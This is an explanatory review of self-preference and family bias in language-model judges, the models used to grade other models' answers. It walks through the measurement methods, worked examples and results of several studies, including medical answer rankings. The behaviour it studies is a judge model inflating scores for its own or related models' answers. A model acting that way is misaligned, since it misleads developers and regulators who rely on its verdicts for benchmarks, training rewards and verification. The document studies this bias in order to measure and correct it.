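# Self-preference and model-family bias in language model judges

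## What a model judge does and what counts as bias

A model judge is a language model that grades or compares answers written by language models. The models that wrote the answers are called candidates. Researchers usually call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge", and developers use it to benchmark their systems and to produce the reward signal in some kinds of training. Its best-known weakness is self-preference, which means that a judge gives its own answers more credit than their quality justifies. Judges can also favour answers that come from related models, appear first in the prompt, are long, or have a certain style.

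Language models came into use as judges because open-ended answers are hard to grade by other means. A short program can mark a multiple-choice test, but not an explanation or a letter. Older automatic measures count the words an answer shares with a reference text, and a good answer to an open question may share very few. People can grade these answers, but they are slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a strong model could stand in for them. In the study, 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared answers from six models, and GPT-4 judged the same comparisons. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human grader 85% of the time on the opening questions, while two human graders agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

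Those averages include both lopsided and close comparisons. GPT-4 almost always agreed with people when one candidate was far better, but only about 70% of the time when the two were close. A judge is least dependable when candidates are close, which is also when a small bias is enough to change their order.

### One answer, three formats

Suppose a user asks why we always see the same side of the Moon, and a candidate answers, "Because the Moon does not spin. The Earth's gravity holds it still as it travels round us, so the far side stays hidden." This answer is short and clear, but it is wrong. The Moon spins once per orbit, which is why the same face stays turned towards us.

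In a **pairwise comparison**, the judge receives a question and two answers, and decides which answer is better or declares a tie. In the standard prompt of Zheng and colleagues, the judge is instructed to give a short explanation before its verdict, to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore the answers' order, their length and the assistants' names. Because judges do not reliably ignore the order, careful users run each comparison twice with the answers swapped, and call it a tie if the verdicts conflict. Comparing every pair among ten candidates this way takes 90 calls to the judge per question, two for each of the 45 pairs.

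A **direct score** needs one call per answer. The judge receives the Moon answer alone and gives it a number, say from 1 to 10. A judge that detects the error might give it a 3, and one that misses it an 8. Zheng and colleagues point out that these scores may not reflect small differences between candidates, and that absolute scores are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when somebody replaces the judge.

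The newest of the formats, the **rubric**, breaks the judgment into yes-or-no rulings on listed criteria. For the Moon question the list might run:

- explains that the Moon turns once per orbit (no);
- names the Earth's gravity as the cause (yes);
- stays under sixty words (yes);
- claims that the Moon does not rotate (yes, and this one costs a point).

With equal weights, the answer earns one point out of three. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) studied this format on several benchmarks in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. One of them, HealthBench, has 5,000 medical conversations and more than 48,000 distinct criteria, each with a weight that the judge never sees. Some criteria require much more judgment than others. A program can check a judge's verdict on the number of words or the presence of commas, but not on whether a reply to a frightened patient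 has the right tone.

### With and without a reference answer

In a pairwise comparison or a direct score, the judge has to work out a correct answer itself unless the prompt contains a reference answer, which is a known correct answer to the question. A rubric can supply some of the same information. The first criterion on the Moon list states that the Moon rotates once per orbit, which is the fact the candidate got wrong, so the error is easy to notice.

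A wrong answer can mislead a model judge even on a question that the judge can solve. One of Zheng and colleagues' examples asks for the total price of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. GPT-4 gave the right total, $280, when asked directly. When asked to judge answers of $115 and $295, it worked out the correct subtotals of $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and declared the second answer correct.

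They then measured the effect on ten mathematics questions, each judged in both orders. With the default prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. Telling it to solve the problem first reduced the failures to 6, and in those it had often repeated the candidate's mistake in its own solution. With a reference answer in the prompt, it failed in 3 trials. Twenty trials is a tiny sample, but a fall from 14 to 3 is unlikely to be chance. GPT-4 had produced the reference answers itself by solving each question in a separate session, so the method could only work on questions it was able to solve. Much of what people want graded, such as advice, plans or long reports, has no single correct answer to put in the prompt.

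### Random error, leniency and bias

Every judge makes mistakes, and most mistakes are harmless to a ranking. To see which ones do damage, it helps to split a score into parts:

score = quality + leniency + favour + noise

Quality is a property of the answer. Leniency is a constant that the judge adds to or subtracts from every candidate's score. Favour depends on the particular pairing of judge and candidate. Noise is drawn anew for each verdict. The table below uses invented data for three candidates. All of Alder's answers deserve 7.0, all of Birch's deserve 6.5, and all of Cedar's deserve 6.0.

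| What the judge adds | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (true quality) | 7.0 | 6.5 | 6.0 | Alder, Birch, Cedar |
| Noise, one answer each | 6 | 8 | 5 | Birch, Alder, Cedar |
| Noise, mean of 400 answers each | 7.1 | 6.5 | 5.9 | Alder, Birch, Cedar |
| Leniency of 1.0 towards everyone | 8.0 | 7.5 | 7.0 | Alder, Birch, Cedar |
| Favour of 1.2 towards Cedar | 7.0 | 6.5 | 7.2 | Cedar, Alder, Birch |

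Noise in a judge's scores can change how answers rank on a single question. If the errors on different questions are independent, though, the error of the mean score shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. If single scores are typically off by 2 points, the mean over 400 questions is typically off by 0.1.

Leniency does not average out, but when the same judge grades every candidate, it moves their scores together and leaves their order unchanged. It can still lift a candidate over a fixed pass mark. If one judge scores Alder and a different judge scores Cedar, the gap between the two scores reflects both the candidates' quality and how lenient each judge is. On a scale with a ceiling, lenient scores also bunch together at the top. In *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), nine models scored one another's answers, and most of the averages fell between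 0.90 and 1.0 on a scale that ends at 1.

Asking more questions does not remove the favour term, because the judge gives Cedar an extra 1.2 points on every question. More data only makes the wrong order look more certain. In the rest of the discussion, bias means error that depends on whose answer the judge is grading. Self-preference is the case where Cedar and the judge are the same model. A judge may also rate its own answers highly because they are good, which is not bias. Spiliopoulou and colleagues separate the two with a regression that has a term for each part of the sum above.

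A judge can also give extra credit to other models in its family, which is called family preference. A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a line of training. Pombal and colleagues give the 27-billion- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3 as an example. Spiliopoulou and colleagues also group successive generations, such as Claude 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Pombal and colleagues note that most models are probably related to some degree, because developers train on similar data or on the output of one another's models, and that there is no agreed way to measure relatedness. Grouping models by country is looser still, since one country may have several developers with separate families.

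Judges sometimes favour a candidate for reasons unrelated to model family. For example, a judge that likes long answers gives extra credit to any candidate that writes at length. In the table, that would look exactly like the row for Cedar.

### The first figures on self-preference

Zheng and colleagues named these biases. Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour answers in a certain position, and verbosity bias is its tendency to favour longer answers. They borrowed the term "self-enhancement bias" from social psychology for a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. To test for self-enhancement bias, they compared win rates, the share of comparisons that a candidate wins, under model judges and under human graders. GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when GPT-4 was the judge than when people were. For Claude-v1, the difference was 25%. GPT-3.5 did not favour its own answers.

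These numbers were widely cited, usually without the caveats. Zheng and colleagues could not tell whether self-enhancement bias existed, because the data were limited, the differences were small, and the judges also favoured some models other than themselves. They also saw no easy way to run a controlled experiment, because rewriting an answer in another model's style is likely to change its quality.

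GPT-4's apparent self-preference is also doubtful because it was the strongest of the six candidates and human votes are noisy. Noise pulls every win rate towards one half, so a judge that merely picked the better answer more consistently than people did would have raised GPT-4's win rate without favouring it. Spiliopoulou and colleagues make the more general criticism that comparing a model's verdicts with people's requires an assumption about how the two sets of scores relate, which the 2023 analysis never stated. The 10% and 25% figures are now only of historical interest, because later work, including theirs and that of Pombal and colleagues, has replaced them with estimates that control for quality and cover newer judges.

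### Two states and a verdict nobody can check

Someone who distrusts a model judge can ordinarily read the answer it evaluated. Bias is much harder to assess when reading the answer is forbidden.

Suppose two rival states want to grade each other's most capable models to learn whether both are keeping to an agreed limit. Neither will hand over its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Neither wants the other to read its model's answers, because a good answer to a question about cyberattacks is useful to an attacker and reveals what the model can do. The test questions also have to stay secret, or the developers could train on them.

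Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that such a test must examine the model actually in use, keep both sides' secrets safe, and measure what it is supposed to measure. For the first two requirements, they suggest a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that keeps its memory encrypted so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software it is running. Each side sends its encrypted material only after checking that the fingerprint matches the program it agreed to.

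Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a small prototype for a developer and an auditor who do not trust each other. It takes in the model and the test and returns a single aggregated result. Their trials on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model used an answer key, a text-similarity measure and a toxicity test, with no model judge. Free-text answers would need one, and Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible with Cryptography*, propose a design for that. Distrustful parties agree on a model, a prompt and a short list of permitted outputs, such as YES and NO, and the sealed model acts as their trusted third party. The paper lists ensuring that the model is free of bias as an unsolved problem. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*,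 have since built a working prototype in which a sealed language model answers questions about several parties' private texts, while a monitor rewrites any output that would reveal a secret.

The closest thing to a full rehearsal took place in November 2026. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) ran Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unpublished safety questions inside a sealed NVIDIA chip. Google did not see the questions, and the evaluators did not see the weights. But staff of AVERI, an independent evaluation institute, decrypted the model's answers and graded them. An evaluation between rival states would not include this human grading.

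The two-state version remains hypothetical, partly because of the hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates today's sealed environments as better suited to bounded tasks on a single chip than to full frontier training runs, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand a determined state. Still, chip designers on both sides, including NVIDIA and Huawei, have built or announced versions of the technology, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). China and the United States also agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, as ABC News (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. Two months later, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined how far the two countries could cooperate on verification.

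In such a test, the strongest candidates for judge may well come from developers in one of the two states. The chip's signature would prove which judge had run, but it would be no evidence that the judge had been fair. Both governments would receive only a few averages, perhaps the 7.0, 6.5 and 7.2 in the table's last row, and could not tell from them whether Cedar had deserved to win or the judge had favoured it. Someone would therefore have to estimate the judge's favouritism before the sealed run, using answers that both sides could read.

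## Telling self-preference from deserved credit

It is hard to measure favouritism by counting how often a judge chooses its own answer, because a strong model often writes the better answer and should choose it. Researchers have found several ways to adjust for the quality of the answers, but they disagree about how much favouritism remains.

### Why a judge's win rate misleads

Leniency drops out of a pairwise comparison, since the judge extends it to both answers. What remains is the gap in quality between the answers and the judge's favour towards its own. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, put the two into one formula:

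P(judge picks its own answer) = σ(d + b)

Here d is the quality of the judge's answer minus the quality of the other answer, and b is the favour. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% for 0 and 88% for 2.

In an invented example, a judge called Elm writes much better answers than its opponent (d = 2) and does not favour them (b = 0), so it picks its own answers 88% of the time. A second judge, Fir, writes answers exactly as good as its opponent's (d = 0) but favours its own a little (b = 0.5), so it picks them 62% of the time. Ranking the two by how often they pick their own answers would wrongly identify Elm as the more biased judge.

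### A trusted outside score

One remedy is to ask a judge with no stake in the matter. The DBG score of Chen, Wang and colleagues, short for the difference between the biased judge and the "gold" judge, is the win rate a judge gives itself minus the win rate that a trusted outside judge gives the same answers:

DBG = average of [σ(d + b) − σ(d)]

A fair judge scores zero no matter how good its own answers are. To produce the gold judgments, the experimenters combined the votes of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, three models from outside the families under test.

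One of their comparisons set Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B against Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. Qwen gave itself a win rate of 52.3%, Llama gave Qwen 50.0%, and the gold judges gave it 54.5%. Qwen's DBG score was therefore −2.2 points, which means that, if anything, it underrated its own answers. Without the gold judges' figure, the other two would have suggested mild self-preference.

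Small models showed much more bias. With Llama 3.1 70B again as the opponent, Qwen2.5-14B had a DBG score of 2.1 points and Qwen2.5-0.5B had a score of 41.7. Chen, Wang and colleagues concluded that larger judges are less biased, but later work has cast doubt on this.

A DBG score depends on how accurate its gold judges are. On 100 comparisons between two Llama models, the gold judges agreed with human annotators 74% of the time, although the overall win rates were close (66% from the gold judges and 63% from people). The score also depends on the opponent. Fir's favour of 0.5 adds 12 points to its win rate when the answers are equally good. The same favour would add only 4 points to Elm's win rate, because Elm already picks itself 88% of the time and has little room to rise. DBG scores from lopsided and even match-ups are therefore not comparable.

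### A regression with separate terms for self and family

Direct scores need a different treatment, because leniency no longer drops out. Spiliopoulou and colleagues used human ratings as the outside standard and fitted this equation to the scores:

judge's score = α + leniency + β·S + γ·[own answer] + λ·[relative's answer] + η + error

S is the average human rating of the answer. The slope β measures how closely the judge follows the human ratings, and each judge has its own slope and leniency. The bracketed terms equal 1 when the description fits and 0 otherwise. γ is the judge's self-preference, and λ is its family preference, which applies only to other models in the family. The constant α is the same for all scores, and η adjusts for the quality being assessed, such as helpfulness or conciseness.

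Suppose a judge has β = 0.8 and γ = 0.25, with everything else at zero. If people rate an answer at 0.5, this judge scores it 0.40 when another model wrote it and 0.65 when the judge wrote it. The extra 0.25 stays the same whether the judge's answers are mostly better or mostly worse than its rivals', so the method can separate self-preference from deserved credit.

The data came from 596 prompts, a mixture of open questions and texts to summarise. Nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families answered every prompt and graded all 5,364 answers on six qualities. Three trained people rated each answer on the same qualities. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human ratings justified. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference. Llama 3 8B had a negative γ, largely because it marked its own answers down for faithfulness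 to the source, a quality on which the human raters saw little difference between models. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) isolates family preference by using only judges that never score their own answers.

These effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale with a maximum of 1. But the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about the same size, so favouritism of that size could decide which of them scored higher.

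The regression can control for quality only as well as the human ratings measure it. The three raters gave identical ratings 81% of the time, but most answers were good and rated highly, so much of that agreement could be chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, averaged 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement. If GPT-4o's answers are better than the raters noticed, any competent judge will score them above what the ratings predict, and the high scores GPT-4o gives itself will look like self-preference. Spiliopoulou and colleagues checked for this by replacing the human ratings with scores from model judges of other families, and the same judges still appeared to favor their own answers.

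They also had to assume that, self-preference aside, judges and people like the same things. If a judge likes long answers more than people do, and also writes long answers, the regression would measure its preference for length as self-preference. Adding a term for length barely changed the estimates, but preferences for tone and formatting could also be mistaken for self-preference.

### Questions with checkable answers

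Mathematics problems and programming tasks need no trusted judge, because a program can check the answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had eleven Qwen, Llama and Gemma models compare their own answers with those of seven fixed opponents. The questions came from three benchmarks: MATH500 for mathematics, MMLU for factual knowledge and MBPP+ for code. They calculated three figures for each judge:

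- self-preference ratio = comparisons in which the judge picks itself ÷ all comparisons
- legitimate share = times the judge picks itself and is right ÷ times it picks itself
- harmful propensity = times the judge picks itself although only the opponent is right ÷ times only the opponent is right

The legitimate share and the harmful propensity use only questions that exactly one of the two models got right. Self-preference, as measured here, is harmful when a judge chooses its own wrong answer over the other model's right one.

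On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B picked itself in 55% of all comparisons. Its legitimate share was 97%, but its harmful propensity was 86%. To see how both can be true, suppose there are 100 questions that only one model got right, and the judge was right on 95 of them and its opponent on 5. If the judge picks itself on 94 of the 95 and on 4 of the 5, then 94 of its 98 votes for itself are deserved, a legitimate share of 96%. Its harmful propensity is 4 out of 5, or 80%. A strong model makes few mistakes, so most of its votes for itself can be deserved even if it nearly always picks itself when only its opponent is right.

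Models that were more accurate at a task were also more accurate at judging it, with correlations from 0.71 to 0.90 across the three benchmarks. But on mathematics and factual knowledge, the stronger models were also more likely to choose their own answer when it was wrong. The models gave all these verdicts without writing out any reasoning. The discussion of remedies covers whether reasoning first helps.

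The 86% average for Qwen2.5-72B's harmful propensity rests on little data. It weights seven opponents equally, and Qwen2.5-72B lost to the weak ones so rarely that a handful of questions could produce a figure of 100%. Five of the seven figures were exactly 100%. Against GPT-4o, the strongest opponent, the figure was 53%.

### The same answer under different judges

A fixed-answer comparison keeps the answer the same and changes only the judge, so it can be used for essays, advice and other work without an answer key, where the true quality is unknown. In the invented scores below, Alder, Birch and Cedar grade their own and each other's answers. Birch is lenient and adds 1.0 to every score, while Cedar adds 1.2 only to the scores of its own answers.

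| Answers by | Score from Alder | Score from Birch | Score from Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder (deserves 7.0) | 7.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| Birch (deserves 6.5) | 6.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Cedar (deserves 6.0) | 6.0 | 7.0 | 7.2 |

Each row contains scores for the same answers, so differences within a row cannot come from quality. Cedar gives its own answers 7.2, and the other two judges give them 6.5 on average, a surplus of 0.7. The same calculation gives Birch a surplus of 1.0 (7.5 against 6.5), but Birch has no self-preference, and its surplus comes entirely from its leniency.

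To remove leniency, compare the same two judges on a third model's answers as well:

self-preference = (own judge − other judge, on the own judge's answers) − (own judge − other judge, on a third model's answers)

With Birch as the other judge and Alder's answers as the third set, Cedar gets (7.2 − 7.0) − (7.0 − 8.0) = 1.2, which equals its favour. With Alder as the other judge and Cedar's answers as the third set, Birch gets (7.5 − 6.5) − (7.0 − 6.0) = 0.

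Using ranks also removes leniency. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, takes the average rank that outside judges give an answer and subtracts the rank given by the model that wrote it. In the table, both outside judges rank Cedar's answers third and Cedar ranks them first, a bias of 2 places. But by ranking itself first, Cedar pushes Birch down to third, so Birch appears to favour itself by half a place.

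Comparing judges' scores for the same answer controls for quality only if every judge can assess it equally well. Cedar might give its own proof a higher score than other judges do because only Cedar can follow the proof, in which case the score would be deserved, or because only Cedar misses a mistake in it.

### When the judge does not know the answer

When a model votes for its own wrong solution to a mathematics problem, it may be favouring itself, or it may be unable to tell which solution is right because it couldn't solve the problem. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that most published evidence for self-preference fails to separate these explanations.

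They define a judge's vote for itself as the probability it assigns to the verdict that its own answer is better. Bias is then the average vote minus the share of comparisons that the judge deserved to win, and it splits into two parts:

bias = (1 − A)·U − A·(1 − R)

A is the share of comparisons in which the judge's answer really is better. U is its average vote for itself when its answer is worse, and R is its average vote for itself when its answer is better. The product (1 − A)·U is unearned credit, and A·(1 − R) is unrecognised merit. The total is the difference between these two products, so it can be near zero even when a judge makes many mistakes of both kinds.

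If a judge picks answers by tossing a coin, U and R are both 0.5 and its verdicts don't depend on who wrote the answers. Its measured bias still changes with how often its own answers deserve to win. If they deserve to win only 10% of the time, its bias is 0.45 − 0.05 = +0.40, and it looks strongly self-preferring. If they deserve to win 90% of the time, its bias is −0.40, and it looks as if it underrates its own answers.

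Roytburg and colleagues reanalysed the experiment that gave Qwen2.5-0.5B a DBG score of 41.7 points. When the model's own answer was worse, its average vote for itself was 49.8%. When they replaced its answer with another model's worse answer, the average vote was 50.0%, so the judge did about as well as random guessing in both cases.

The replacement is the heart of their method. For each question on which the judge's answer was wrong or inferior, they found another model whose answer had also lost to the same opponent's answer. They then calculated:

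surplus = vote for the judge's own worse answer − vote for another model's worse answer

In a plain-language summary of *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, the researchers say they looked for judges that decide worse when one of the answers is their own than when both come from other models. The question and the better answer stay the same in both comparisons, so an unsure judge should be about as unsure each time. Only a surplus of bad decisions when the judge's own answer is present counts as evidence of self-preference.

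They reran four earlier studies with 16 judges on nine datasets covering mathematics, code, factual knowledge, reading comprehension, instructions, translation, truthfulness and two sets of news summaries. On average, the judge's uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. The surplus was zero or negative in 44% of the experiments, and half of the experiments no longer had statistically significant results.

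The 89.6% appears to be a simple average of the percentage reductions across the experiments, excluding the news summaries. Some reductions exceed 100% because the judge voted for other models' bad answers more often than for its own. Capping these at 100% would lower the average only to about 85%, so the main finding does not depend on these larger values.

What survives is concentrated in certain judges and tasks, as a selection of their results shows:

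| Judge | Task | Vote for own worse answer | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | news summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 49.2% | −17.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | instructions (AlpacaEval) | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | code (MBPP+) | 25.8% | +10.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | knowledge (MMLU) | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | mathematics (MATH500) | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | instructions (AlpacaEval) | 43.5% | +22.9 points |
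| Llama 3.3 70B | knowledge (MMLU) | 65.4% | +23.3 points |

A surplus of 20 points is a large bias. The 89.6% is a share of all the votes that judges cast for their own answers when those answers were worse, including votes that any unsure judge would cast, so it doesn't show that the remaining bias is small. The correction also changes which judges look most biased. On code, Qwen2.5-72B moved from among the least biased of the eleven judges to the most biased.

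The surviving effects may still contain some deserved credit. Two answers can both be wrong while one is far more convincing, and a large model's mistakes are probably more convincing than a small model's. Roytburg and colleagues tested this by using only the two replacement models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. Averaged over mathematics, code and knowledge, the surplus fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points for Qwen2.5-72B and from 11.6 to 3.9 for Qwen2.5-32B. The researchers regard the results as consistent with their main method, and the direction is the same, but for the largest judges the choice of replacement clearly affects the size of the surplus. Leaving out replacements from the judge's own family made little difference.

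### How far the result carries

The 16 judges belong to the GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3, Llama 4, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 generations, all well behind the strongest models of late 2026, so uncertainty may not explain nine tenths of self-preference in newer judges. A more capable judge is less often unsure, which should reduce the part that uncertainty explains. The surplus also tended to grow with model size. On MMLU it rose through the Qwen2.5 models from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 10.3, 12.9, 17.1 and then 19.3 points at 72 billion. Chen, Wang and colleagues saw the opposite trend in their DBG scores, which had counted small judges' guesswork as bias.

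Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on newer judges in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. They avoided hard questions and wrong answers by using pairs of equally good answers. They counted two answers as equally good if their average scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by no more than 0.25 on a ten-point scale. For each of 20 judges, they calculated how often the judge chose its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted how often it chose a designated answer by another model in pairs that did not include its own.

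Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured others' answers, and three showed almost no bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74% of pairs against a baseline of 43%, a bias of +0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19% against a baseline of 42%, a bias of −0.23. Because the answers in each pair were about equally good, confusion over hard questions alone is unlikely to explain these differences.

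They could still reflect a judge's general preference for a certain length or style. Yang and colleagues argue that subtracting the baseline removes this preference, but their baseline counts each pair of other models' answers both ways round. A preference for long answers therefore cancels out within the baseline, yet it still affects how often a judge chooses its own answers if those answers are long. LongCat may favour its own answers because of how they are written rather than because they are its own.

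So Roytburg and colleagues' criticism holds for the older results, but some judges do favor their own outputs more than quality justifies. The cause is less clear. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) similarly argues that most reported self-preference may come from measurement flaws and that the mechanism behind the rest is still contested.

### When the judge shares the mistake

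In the earlier example, a model explained the hidden side of the Moon by claiming that the Moon does not spin. If the same model judged that answer, the same error would lead it to pass the answer. It would also pass the same explanation from any other model.

A model's false beliefs appear more often in its own answers than in other models' answers, so a judge that misses the resulting errors will wrongly pass its own answers more often than others'. A fixed-answer comparison would record this as self-preference, although in one sense it is not favouritism, because the judge would give the same verdict whoever wrote the answer.

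The pattern is strong in medicine. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked six models questions about medical images and collected 20,394 wrong answers. Each model then judged all the wrong answers, including its own, without knowing which model had written them. Even after adjustments for how permissive each judge was and how plausible each model's errors were, all six were more likely to accept their own errors than the others', with odds of acceptance 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. If a judge accepts 60% of other models' errors, odds three times as high would mean accepting about 82% of its own.

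Many of these judges probably shared the mistake. When the researchers hid the answer and had the model solve the problem again, it repeated the same error or a compatible one in 79% of cases. Jin and colleagues leave the mechanism open, since a familiar style could also play a part. In a smaller test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, judges also favoured their own right answers, though on average by 7 points less than their own wrong ones. The researchers take this as a sign that judges have a general self-preference as well as a specific preference for their own errors. But a judge that simply agrees with its own beliefs would also accept more of its own right answers, so the test does not settle the matter.

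A better test replaces the judge's wrong answer with one from another model that reached the same false conclusion. Roytburg and colleagues did this as a check on their method. The surplus was then zero or negative for eight of eleven judges, but Llama 3.3 70B still gave its own version 13 points more, Qwen2.5-32B 12 points and Qwen2.5-72B 8 points. The false conclusion cannot explain those differences, because both answers contained it. The wording or the reasoning must have mattered, but it is unknown whether it served as a mark of authorship or was more persuasive.

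A judge may pass its own wrong answer because it favours its own writing or because it makes the same error when grading. The cause makes no difference to someone who only wants to know whether the answer is right, but it matters a great deal to anyone trying to repair the judge. Disguising the author's style might weaken favouritism but would leave the error in place, while a reference answer could correct it. The cause also affects who gains. Under favouritism, a rival that makes the same mistake still loses the point, whereas an error in the judge benefits every candidate that shares it, whoever built the candidate.

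## How much recent judges favour their own answers

Three studies from 2026 measured self-preference in judges mostly newer than those Roytburg and colleagues reanalysed. In one, judges ranked medical answers; in another, they applied yes-or-no criteria; and in the third, they judged pairs of answers of equal quality. A fourth study tested two older judges in languages other than English. Most judges favoured their own answers, but by very different amounts, and several marked their own answers down.

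### Eight judges rank medical answers

The newest judges appear in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, which used 620 questions that practising US doctors had typed into OpenEvidence, a medical platform. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family, answered every question once and then judged the answers. For each question, a judge saw all eight answers together, in random order and without names. It scored each one from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness. It then ranked them from best to worst with no ties, and the ranking did not have to follow the scores.

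The main measure, introduced in the previous section, is the average place outside judges gave an answer minus the place given by the model that wrote it. All eight judges favoured their own answers on this measure. The bias averaged 1.22 places out of a possible seven (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). Correcting for the order in which judges saw the answers did not change the average.

In the table below, the two columns of average places follow from the win rates and rank biases that the study reports.

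| Judge | Place of its answers, outside judges | Place of its answers, own ranking | Rank bias | Score bias | Own-answer win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
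| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol stands out for how much it favoured its own answers. It ranked them close to the top of the list, while the other judges ranked them slightly below the middle.

Sol could be right. A blind review by physicians was still incomplete when the study appeared, so it is unknown which judge's ranking is closest to a doctor's. That review may change the figures for single judges, but it can hardly change the average, because the places of eight answers average 4.5 whatever the correct order is. The judges put their own answers at 3.4 on average, so together they overrated them by about 1.1 places. The remaining 0.15 of the 1.22 is the side effect of ranking that made Birch look biased in the earlier example.

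### Why the three measures disagree

The study also reports a score bias, which is the judge's average score for its own answer minus the outside judges' average score for the same answer. It also reports an own-answer win rate, which is the share of rival answers that a judge places below its own. The three measures often give conflicting results.

Win rate understates how much the Qwen judges favour their own answers. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its answers above only 30% of its rivals' answers, but its answers were weak, and the outside judges ranked them above only about 20%. It also scored its own answers 0.64 points higher than the outside judges did, the second-largest score bias of the eight judges. The extra points did little to raise its rank because the next-best answers were so far ahead.

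Claude Opus 5 has the opposite profile. It ranked its own answer above 99.4% of rivals, but the outside judges also ranked Opus first, and their rankings imply a win rate of 86%. Opus gave its own answers almost the same scores as the outside judges did. Its rank bias of 0.97 is hard to interpret. An answer that others place at 2.0 can rise by only one place, so this is nearly the largest bias Opus could have shown. Some of the bias may also come from outside judges ranking their own answers above Opus's.

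GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the outside judges did, yet ranked them above 94% of rivals. It probably scores every candidate strictly and gives most others even lower scores than its own. A judge's overall strictness or leniency affects the score bias, so the researchers treat the rank bias as their main measure.

When a judge is unsure and ranks partly at random, it pulls every answer towards the middle of the list, which lifts weak answers. If Qwen 3.8 27B ranked at random on 13% of the questions and agreed with the outside judges on the rest, its own answers would rise from rank 7.0 to about 6.7 without any favouritism. That rise is as large as its measured bias. To explain its bias the same way, Qwen 3.5 122B would have to rank at random on about a third of the questions, which is less plausible. Judge uncertainty, the objection that Roytburg and colleagues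 raised, could therefore explain some of the Qwen judges' bias. It could explain almost none of the GPT judges' bias, since random ranking would have raised Sol's answers by less than 0.2 places and lowered Terra's.

### Without criteria, with names and in conversation

Judges might favour their own answers because their style of writing fits the five criteria. To test this, the researchers had all eight judges rank the answers to 100 of the questions again on overall quality, with no criteria in the prompt. The average bias was 1.26 places, about the same as before. Qwen 3.8 27B was the only judge whose interval now included zero. The criteria had little effect on the rankings in general, since rankings made with and without them agreed on the better of two answers 91.5% of the time.

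In another run, on 200 questions, each answer carried the name of the model that wrote it. The average bias fell by 0.094 places, from 1.24. Judges evidently don't need a name to favour their own answers, so hiding names does little to prevent the bias.

The medical subject mattered little. The average bias ranged from 0.91 places in radiology to 1.54 in family medicine, and differences that large could arise by chance. The differences between judges were more than four times as large.

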